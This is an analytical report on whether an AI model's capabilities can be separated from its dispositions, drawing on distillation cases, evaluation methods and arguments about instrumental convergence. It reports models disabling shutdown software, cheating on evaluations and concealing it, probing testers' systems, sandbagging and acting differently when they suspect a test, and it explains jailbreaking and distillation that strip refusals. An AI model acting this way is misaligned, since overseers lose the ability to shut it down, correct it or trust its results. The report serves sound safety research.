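# Separating an AI model's capabilities from its dispositions

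## What a capability is, what a disposition is, and how a model gets both

The capabilities of an AI model are what it can do, such as write software, translate a contract or find a weakness in a computer network. Its dispositions are what it tends to do, such as refuse certain requests, admit a mistake, flatter a user or carry on with a task after someone has told it to stop. Researchers and companies have begun to ask how far the two can be separated, because customers retrain models, rivals imitate them and thieves may copy them. Any of these could preserve a model's skills but lose its restraint, or carry over a bad habit.

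In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own model in coding and the use of software tools (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Suppose the training worked and MiniMax's model came to write code about as well as Claude. Would it also refuse to write a computer virus, report a failed test honestly, and take care not to delete a user's files?

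Anthropic says models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and OpenAI gives the same warning about copies of its own models in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. But "safeguards" can cover two things. Some are filters that read requests and checks on who holds an account. These run on the company's computers, so a rival who has only Claude's answers never gets them. Claude also refuses some requests out of a habit it learned in training, and it would take experiments to find out whether such a habit passes into another model through answers about code.

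Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, ran a controlled version of the case. They made two variants of one model, nearly equal in skill, and trained one to accept a risk of human harm for the sake of its assigned goal and the other to avoid that risk. Both variants then answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller models on only the correct answers. The smaller models gained skill and, in most pairings, also leaned towards the attitude of the variant that had written the answers, although the questions had nothing to do with harm. But tests of whether they refused harmful requests showed no consistent shift. Asking whether a model's "character" is passed on with its skill is therefore of little use unless we specify which tendency we mean and how we would measure it.

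### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, give an account precise enough for that purpose. They start from fragility. A wine glass is fragile while it stands unbroken on a shelf, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. To measure a property of this sort, one holds the object fixed, varies the conditions and records how often the result follows. For the glass, the condition to vary is the force of the blow. For an AI system they write the quantity as

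p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given the context π and the properties θ of the system itself. During a measurement θ stays fixed and the tester varies π, which takes in whatever about the situation might affect the behaviour: the length of the problem, the wording of the request, signs that somebody is watching. The tester does not have to know what goes on inside the system, any more than a glassmaker needs a theory of molecular bonds to find the force at which a glass breaks.

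Some components of π are task demands, which make a behaviour easier or harder to carry out. In arithmetic these might be the number of steps and the number of digits, and in a cyberattack, the number of separate weaknesses that the attacker must chain together. Other components are incentives, which change whether the system is inclined to attempt the behaviour, such as a moral justification, a user who seems vulnerable, or a hint of monitoring. A system's capability is reflected in how p changes with the demands, and its propensity in how p changes with the incentives. Voudouris and colleagues follow philosophical usage in calling both of these "dispositions", but here the word means only what they call a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do, and notes that the European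 Union's code of practice for AI already suggests taking both into account.

*DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) reports a real example of behaviour that changes with a cue. When the Beijing testing group Fangcun AI warned a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the instructions also told it to allow shutdown, it disabled the software in 2% of tests. The extra instruction did not make the software harder to disable, so the difference reflects the model's disposition, not its capability. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, which may have altered its behaviour.

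This example, with invented numbers, shows how capabilities and dispositions combine. Someone asks a model to break into a computer, and the job takes two, six or twelve steps. The model tries 10% of the time if the person gives no reason, and 90% of the time if the person shows a contract to test that computer's security.

| Steps in the task | Success when the model tries | Overall success, no reason given | Overall success, contract shown |
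|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 6 | 70% | 7% | 63% |
| 12 | 20% | 2% | 18% |

The second column is the capability, and the gap between the last two columns comes from the disposition. Another model might attempt every request but have so little skill that it succeeds at six-step jobs only 7% of the time. A tester who gave both models the six-step job without giving a reason would record 7% for each and might call them equally safe. Retraining both to always attempt the job would raise the skilled model's success rate to 70% and leave the other's at 7%.

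The multiplication behind the table assumes that the reason affects only whether the model tries, not how well it then does the work. A model that accepted the job and then did it badly on purpose would break that assumption. The curve for skill falls as tasks get harder, but dispositions need not follow such a simple curve. Voudouris and colleagues note that in some tasks, both too much and too little honesty can be unsafe. Still, the general point has some support beyond the invented table. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of model performance improve when they use measured propensities as well as capabilities.

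The phrase "when the model tries" matters because a model can have a capability without showing it. Philosophers have long needed a similar condition for human abilities, since a pianist who declines to play does not lose her ability. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) includes the condition in its definition of intelligence, under which an intelligent agent would succeed at a task if it were motivated to perform it and the conditions allowed success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the corresponding distinction in AI testing, between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). Testers call their efforts to close the gap between the two elicitation. For instance, they may reword a request, supply better tools or retrain the model so that it stops refusing.

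### The model and what surrounds it

A model's character is the set of its stable dispositions. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines the word in much the same way, but applies it to the whole system, including the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation and the filters on the system's output. That suits the paper's subject, the effect of AI on society, because society deals with the finished product. It is less suited to questions about copying. Under that definition, a thief who took the model without the filters would have only part of its character. The definition would then settle whether character is copied along with the model, which is a question for experiment. In this report, "character" refers to the model alone.

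An affordance is a means of acting that a deployment gives a model, such as a tool, a password, network access or money. With different affordances, the same model can pay an invoice in one product but only explain how to pay it in another. Voudouris and colleagues would say that the system with tools has different capabilities from the model in isolation. That is true of the system, but calling the tools affordances lets us distinguish the skill of planning a payment from having a bank account.

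A safeguard is a protection added around the model, such as an account check, a monitor, or a classifier (a program that sorts requests or answers into permitted and forbidden). An operator can switch it off without changing the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the word more widely, for protections in training as well as in deployment and monitoring. In the narrower sense used here, a refusal that comes from training is a disposition, not a safeguard. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British and American government institutes that test AI examined leading closed American models with the system-level safeguards disabled, to see the most that the models could do. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind filters to a fragile glass in a protective box, which may keep the glass from breaking but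 doesn't make it less fragile.

### How training produces both

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and what it does with a piece of text depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including both skills and habits, and nothing marks which numbers produce which. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards, and can train it further. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

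Training begins with pretraining. The model is given text from an enormous collection and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since either could follow in a real document.

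Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). When the reward reflects human preferences, the model learns, among other things, to decline harmful requests. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) and most of the field call this behaviour refusal. The reward can also come from an automatic check of whether the model solved a hard problem. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how models use tools such as web search and coding environments and learn from these successes which strategies work.

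Pretraining and post-training each shape both a model's capabilities and its dispositions, so undoing post-training would not cleanly separate the two. Reinforcement learning on hard problems builds skill, and post-training grew substantially during 2025, according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, so post-training now builds a good part of a model's ability as well as shaping its conduct. Pretraining also contributes to character, because a base model must imitate the people who speak in a dialogue to predict it. Anthropic's theory is that post-training mostly refines a human-like character that the base model could already play.

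Distillation, the method used in the MiniMax case, trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers, its written reasoning or its judgments about which of several answers is best. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, how much skill the student gains depends in part on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. The student can also gain skills beyond those shown in the outputs. OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless coding answers may learn things that are useful in a cyberattack.

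A student trained in this way learns from a sample of the teacher's behaviour, not from its weights, and what the sample contains depends on which questions were asked. For example, a rival who asks the teacher only about code will collect few refusals for a student to imitate.

### Three meanings of "separable"

The claim that capabilities and dispositions are separable can mean that they are different concepts, that they can vary independently in principle, or that someone can separate them in a real model with acceptable tradeoffs.

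Capabilities and dispositions are clearly different concepts, since a model that can do something won't necessarily do it. Voudouris and colleagues describe the two families of property as "conceptually independent". But we can infer little from this about any actual model, because the two may still be correlated, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are different concepts.

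Independent variation is a stronger claim, and the two teachers that Tang and Yen built illustrate it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the harm-accepting variant scored 74.0% and the harm-avoiding variant 74.5%. On a test where an assigned goal conflicts with people's safety, the harm-accepting variant avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding variant in 56.3%. So at that level of skill, a model's skill does not determine its disposition to avoid harm. Other dispositions may depend more on capability. A model cannot reliably warn of a danger it cannot foresee, and it cannot be candid about the limits of its knowledge without some sense of where they lie. Capability may also depend on disposition, since a model that gave up at the first obstacle would never finish a long task, though it is not obvious whether persistence should count as a skill or a tendency.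 Fangcun's researchers attribute some of the DeepSeek model's worst conduct to its drive to finish the job, which a customer with a long job would pay for.

Most of the current disagreement is about what happens in practice when someone tries to separate capabilities from dispositions. The attempt may take money and computing power, reduce the model's skill, or leave unwanted tendencies in place. Restraint, at least, can be lost easily, even by accident. In *DART* (2026), a student model learned to reason from its teacher without acquiring the constraints that kept the teacher's output safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks could weaken refusals the student already had.

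Adding restraint, or keeping a bad tendency out, looks harder. The students of Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher avoided more harm to people, but they also more often rejected the practical option when only property was at risk. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried to pass on a teacher's skills without its bad aims. They kept the skill gains of ordinary distillation and substantially reduced the transfer of an unwanted trait, but that trait was a preference for a certain animal, a mild stand-in for hostile intentions that a model conceals.

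How much separation is enough depends on who wants it. A criminal who wants an attack tool can tolerate a copy that still refuses one request in ten, because he can ask again. A developer who wants the skill without a hidden bad habit needs the habit gone in almost every situation, including ones nobody thought to test.

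## The argument that danger lies in capability and not in character

One argument is that a model is dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its character. Criminal misuse supports this view, since a criminal who can ask again, or retrain a stolen model until it stops refusing, has little reason to care what its developer taught it. An argument that predates today's language models reaches a similar conclusion about systems that act with no criminal behind them. According to this argument, a capable enough agent would have reason to gather resources and resist correction under almost any goal, so a harmless-sounding goal is no protection. The two arguments need different premises, so a good objection to one may not apply to the other.

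### When a person supplies the aim

The misuse version goes as follows.

1. Some people with harmful aims will get to use a capable model.
2. Such a person can make the model attempt what he wants, whatever dispositions its training gave it.
3. Once the model makes the attempt, its success depends only on its capability and its affordances.
4. So the harm that these people do with a model depends on its capability and affordances, and not on its character.

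MacAskill and Davidson think character matters a great deal, yet they give good support for the second premise. Users can get around a model's character by jailbreaking it (wording requests so that it doesn't refuse), splitting a task into parts, rewriting its standing instructions, or fine-tuning it. Someone determined to seize power unethically can also ignore the model's objections or tell it to behave differently.

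A simple sum makes the argument easier to test:

expected number of harms = opportunities × P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, affordances)

An opportunity is any occasion on which the model could do the harm in question. P(attempt) is the average chance that it tries, which depends on its dispositions. The last factor is the chance that it succeeds if it tries, given its tools and access. The sum counts harms without weighing how bad each one is.

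Suppose that a gang has stolen a model's weights and wants to use the model to break into 100 company networks. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.) Before any retraining, the model would attempt 2% of such requests and succeed in 30% of its attempts, which gives 100 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6 expected break-ins. If the gang retrains it to attempt 98% of them, the expected number rises to 29.4. A more scrupulous model that initially attempted only 0.2% would also produce 29.4 after the same retraining, provided that it was equally skilled and the retraining did not reduce its skill. A less skilled model, with a success rate of 5%, would produce 4.9. The argument therefore holds for this gang, because retraining removes the difference in character but not the difference in skill.

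If the gang has only a paid account with the developer, it can't retrain the model, but it can repeat a request. If each try has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one attempt in k tries is 1 − 0.98^k, or about 87% after 100 tries. If the developer closes the account after ten refusals, the gang's chance of getting an attempt falls to 18% with the first model and to 2% with the scrupulous one. The second premise fails here, because the gang can no longer make the model attempt whatever it likes, and the ninefold difference in risk comes from character. That difference depends on the account limit, because with unlimited tries the gang would almost certainly get an attempt from either model eventually. It also depends on the tries being independent. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, which puts him closer to the position of the gang with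 the weights.

### When nobody supplies the aim

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Even if nobody designed it to value survival or power, the robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it cannot play chess when it is off. It also has a reason to take over other machines, because more computing power would improve its game.

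Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, divided the reasoning into two theses that most later writers have adopted. The autonomy version of the argument uses them as follows.

1. A highly capable agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake.
2. Under almost any final goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents changes to the goal.
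3. A capable enough agent will recognise this and act on it, unless something counteracts the tendency.
4. Such an agent could get its way against human opposition.
5. So a capable enough agent is dangerous under almost any final goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles on a graph, and the second the instrumental convergence thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any purpose, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. An intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal.

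Orthogonality fits with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, since an agent could then learn every moral truth and still not care. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

The instrumental convergence thesis covers five intermediate aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal could pursue them. One whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources afterwards to check the count again and again, as long as the extra checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Bostrom also describes cases where these aims may not hold. An agent among rivals of equal power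 may find that they already hold the resources, and one without the technology to expand easily may find expansion not worthwhile. An agent might even change its final goal, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody supposes that they have a drive to do it.

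Character still matters under Omohundro's definition, because the definition allows that something in an agent's own goals can counteract the tendency. The argument groups the chess player, the sand counter and the paperclip maker together as dangerous, which makes the few safe kinds of goal extremely valuable. Bostrom accepts that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he thinks one that calculates the digits of pi would probably be easier to build. Omohundro doubts that barriers around the agent would be enough. An agent with reason to rewrite its own code would treat a lock on that code as one more problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to altering itself, it might build a second agent to do the work. He concludes that designers must include human values in such systems from the start.

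This argument also makes good conduct hard to interpret. Bostrom imagines an agent that calculates pi and cooperates with people because cooperation yields more digits. If destroying humanity would yield more, its conduct would change at once. A tester who saw only the cooperative period would record a friendly disposition, and the record would be accurate for the incentives tested.

### A million unsupervised tasks

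The same calculation gives a different answer when no one is trying to cause harm. Suppose a company uses a model for a million unsupervised routine jobs a year. In each job, the model comes across a password it isn't allowed to use but that would let it finish sooner. It tries the password once in 10,000 jobs, and half of these attempts get it into a system where it does some damage.

| Version of the model | P(attempt) | P(success) | Expected harms per year |
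|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01% | 50% | 50 |
| More skilled | 0.01% | 100% | 100 |
| Less scrupulous | 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| More scrupulous | 0.001% | 50% | 5 |

Perfect skill would only double the harm, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The attempt rate can rise much further, and an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small for most tests to detect, adds 450 harms a year. If the original model had succeeded in only one attempt in a million, the success rate could have risen further than the attempt rate. Which of the two matters more depends on where each starts and how far someone can change it.

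The misuse version of the argument fails here at its first premise, because no one involved has a harmful aim. The autonomy version fails at its third premise. Even if every capable agent has some reason to try to get more access, a given model might do so once in 1,000 jobs or once in 100,000. Actual models can differ in this way. Tang and Yen's two variants were almost equally skilled, but one avoided harm to people far more often than the other, at least in written test scenarios.

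The three factors also affect one another. As a model becomes more capable, people give it longer jobs and wider permissions, which adds opportunities and raises the damage that each success can do. If Bostrom is right, a more capable agent is more likely to notice that extra resources would help it, so P(attempt) may rise with skill unless training holds it down. And since every copy of a model shares the same dispositions, harms may come in clusters. A company could learn from its mistakes if an average of 50 harms a year meant about one a week, but not if it meant nine years with none and then 500 in a month, after some change at the company exposed a tendency that no earlier job had revealed.

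### Whether a clever agent would change its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the autonomy argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders' claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities extended far beyond the human level. Their claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

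They illustrate this with an imaginary, much improved program for the board game Go. Programs that beat every human at Go already exist, and they threaten nobody because they consider only what happens on the board. The improved program would become dangerous only if it could think beyond the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But a system that can do that, they argue, should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, and whether it ought to keep its promises. They see no principled reason why it would reflect on everything else relevant to winning but not on ethics.

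Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could think all of these thoughts and still not change its goal, because it can only judge another goal by the one it already holds. An agent that maximises paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would nearly always carry on as before. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the agent takes up ecosystem protection, and promises an enormous heap of paperclips if it does. The agent would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

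He concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true, and adds that an objective morality might not favour human survival anyway. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory under attack.

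Häggström's reply defeats the claim that reflection must lead a clever agent to better goals, but it doesn't show that any particular system has a fixed goal to reflect from. Häggström doubts whether people have one, and some AI systems may not have final goals at all. The dispute hardly affects the misuse version of the argument. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, and a gang with stolen weights would need only that capability to do such damage.

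### From possible minds to trained models

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. Bostrom notes that it makes most combinations of intelligence and goal logically possible, but does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent the goal one wants would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers move from this modest claim about possibility to a much stronger one about the AI that people are likely to build, and so exaggerate the chance that it will be hostile.

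Even if two equally skilled models could exist, one kind and one cruel, there may be no procedure that turns the kind one into the cruel one and leaves its skills intact. Similarly, an architect can design a house with or without a certain wall, but the owner may not be able to remove that wall once the house is built. Whether a procedure for changing a model's character in this way exists depends on how training has arranged that model's weights, and arguments about which minds are possible can't settle it.

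A more radical objection, which goes by the name of the obliqueness thesis, denies that minds divide neatly into a part that holds goals and a part that gets cleverer. One of the reasons for it is mathematical. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world w, P(w) is the probability that the agent gives to each state, and U(a, w) is how much it values the result of the action in that state. Double the probability of every rainy state, halve the values in those states, and every product stays the same. (Rescaling the probabilities so that they again add up to one multiplies each action's total by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.) Somebody who takes an umbrella may think that rain is likely or may hate getting wet, and her choice alone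 won't tell us which. If behaviour leaves the line between belief and value open, and becoming more intelligent means revising one's beliefs, it is hard to be sure that values will stay put.

Learning can also change what a goal means. An agent that sets out to keep a forest in its natural state may discover that the forest has always been changing, and it must then decide what it was trying to preserve. An agent may also change its preferences to make them consistent. Omohundro's talk describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who would therefore keep paying to travel in circles without gaining anything. He expects capable systems to rid themselves of preferences like these. If he is right, some sets of preferences are incompatible with high intelligence.

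The objection weakens the idea that a model's values can be replaced without affecting its capabilities, but it does not show that intelligence brings kindness. On the obliqueness thesis, values shift as intelligence grows but do not all converge. Häggström considers a similar possibility, in which an AI's goal changes over time and can settle at any of a limited number of end points. Designers would then have less freedom than orthogonality would allow, but they would still have to make sure that the system started near a good end point.

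In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) fears a different, unintended kind of separation. He predicts that AI systems will at some point work very well in areas far beyond their training and be able to reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees can't. He expects their capabilities to carry over to these new areas, but not their alignment, the fit between their aims and ours. He calls this the "sharp left turn". A plausible mechanism is that no experiment exposes a mistaken goal the way a collapsing bridge exposes a false belief about engineering.

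*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will act and how closely people will supervise them. It tries to reconcile the two positions and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Both positions are forecasts, and neither has a decisive experiment to support it. But if Soares is right, the attempt rates in the table above are of limited use. A company could measure P(attempt) accurately over a million routine jobs and still not know what it would be once the model was far more capable and did something no model had done before.

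### The case for character

MacAskill and Davidson, who write for the research organisation Forethought, argue that the character of AI systems is a main influence on how well the future goes. They cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 received a satellite warning of an American nuclear launch, correctly judged it a false alarm, and did not pass it on, although protocol required him to. They also cite the 1991 coup in Moscow, which collapsed after special forces commanders refused the organisers' order to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. Petrov could have reported the warning and the soldiers could probably have taken the building, so differences in capability explain neither outcome. As AI systems take over work in armies, companies and governments, MacAskill and Davidson expect some of them to end up in similar positions. They also expect small effects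 to matter, since a slight change in how a model advises people could add up to a large effect over hundreds of millions of conversations.

One of their scenarios reveals a gap in the misuse argument. A member of a doomsday cult orders DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers to make a biological weapon. An AI that manages logistics for a large company notices that the suspicious orders are all going to one address. If its developer has trained it only to do its job, it does nothing, but if it has learned to act as a good citizen, it alerts the authorities. Even if the cultist has removed every scruple from his own model, his success still depends on the character of a model he doesn't control. The third premise, that only capability and affordances matter once the attempt begins, is therefore false in this case. However, a model that reports people will sometimes report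 innocent ones, and over millions of orders even a low rate of false alarms would be a serious problem.

The main objection MacAskill and Davidson consider is that competition will erase these differences in character. Companies will build whatever sells, armies will want models that don't refuse orders, and human instructions will determine most of the rest. They regard this as a serious constraint but give four reasons why developers still have some choice. Competition is loose enough that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably and all survive. Some changes would cost a company almost nothing and could still do a lot of good, especially in rare events such as a constitutional crisis, where market pressure has little effect. Early choices can also last, because people come to expect what they are used to and because each generation of AI helps build the next. Finally, governments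 will make demands about AI character once the systems are powerful enough to threaten them, and it would be better to work out acceptable terms beforehand than during a crisis.

The point about rare events is the best of these, but a company gets little feedback on how its model behaves in situations that almost never arise. It may choose a character for them and not learn until too late that training produced a different one. On whether training can reliably produce the chosen character, MacAskill and Davidson say only that alignment researchers have told them it helps models to generalise in better-aligned ways. Their other examples also support more than one conclusion. In one, a model with an admirable character sabotages a military operation that it reasonably believes to be unjust, and the armed forces replace it with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

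All four reasons concern models that a company still controls. They are much weaker when somebody else holds the weights and can retrain the model. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that if open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones, users could fine-tune them to have a wide range of characters that suit their preferences.

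## Measuring what a model can do apart from what it will do

To do the previous section's calculations with real numbers, a tester needs to measure separately how often a model attempts a harmful act and how often it succeeds when it tries. Most tests record only whether the act happened, which depends on both.

A model that refuses to write attack software and a model that doesn't know how both score zero on a test of writing it, so the score doesn't show whether a model that refuses has the capability. A model might also do a task badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. This is harder to detect than a refusal because it looks like an ordinary failure.

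Lack of skill can hide a disposition in the same way. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that a set-up error had made unsolvable. The model kept looking for a way round the problem and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt failed, though AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. A results table that listed only solved and unsolved exercises would have shown an ordinary failure. In other tests, skill makes a disposition look better than it is. Tests of honesty often count true answers, so a model that learns more facts will score higher even if it is no more honest.

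A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, and training can make it better at recognising tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of the earlier GPT-5.5. Sol may have suspected tests less often, or only mentioned its suspicions less often.

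### The usual remedies

To measure a capability, testers first try to make sure that the model attempts the task. They may ask the developer for a version with its refusals trained away, or have the safeguards switched off. When AISI tested Sol's hacking skills, it disabled the classifiers "to measure underlying capability", according to OpenAI. Unlike switching off a classifier, training away refusals changes the model's weights. The tester then measures a slightly different model from the one on sale, and the extra training may have added or removed some skill.

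Testers also give the model better tools, more time and more computing power. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Even after extensive elicitation, a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, because another method might have brought it out.

AISI's results from December 2026 illustrate this. AISI disabled the safeguards on three OpenAI models and gave them the authorised task of taking control of part of a simulated company network. Sol failed every time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had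 intended, so their success doesn't mean they could break into any well-defended company. AISI also described the results as the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so the test may have missed some of what they can do.

Measuring a disposition requires almost the opposite approach. Testers use the model as customers will use it, make the task easy enough that skill hardly matters, and vary the incentives, as Fangcun did when it told the DeepSeek model to allow shutdown. A model trained to stop refusing would be useless for this purpose, so testers need at least two sets of tests, and often two versions of the model, to measure both capabilities and dispositions.

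### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a task an AI system can handle, measured by the time a person would need rather than the time the model takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

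When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
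|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have, or that finding a loophole is as good as solving the task. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

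Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the tester discards the runs where it cheated. If it had never cheated, it might have solved between three and eight of the tasks, and rescoring the same ten runs can't narrow that range. The tester needs new runs, either with the loopholes closed or with a stronger reason for the model to follow the rules. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so strengthening that reason may be practical.

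The highest estimate still has some use, because finding a loophole takes skill, and that skill matters to anyone who wants to know what Sol could do in a badly protected network. But METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

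In its own hacking tests, AISI found no clear tendency for more skilled models to cheat more. Such a pattern might have let testers correct for the cheating. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% of runs for Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI thinks the details of each model's training substantially affect the rate. It treats its figures as minimums because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed some attempts. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

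METR found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported the cheating and concealment, so it would probably also have noticed something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to evade detection. The reasoning is sensible, but it means a low rate of observed misconduct could reflect either a better disposition or a better ability to hide a bad one. METR says telling the two apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't normally get before a model's release.

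### When one model refuses and the other doesn't

In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it, according to a news digest from the design company ZURB.

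SaferAI obtained strong evidence that Opus 4.7 tends to refuse, but no complete measure of how well it can do the tasks. The unfinished benchmark is missing data, and counting each refusal as a wrong answer would make the model look harmless even in the hands of someone who could get past its refusals. GLM-5.2 presents the opposite problem, because a model that refuses nothing is dangerous only if it is also good at the work.

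Other tests suggest that GLM-5.2 is fairly good at hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another open model performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. But skill in one area is a poor guide to skill in another. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering benchmark, which was designed to avoid problems the models might have seen in training.

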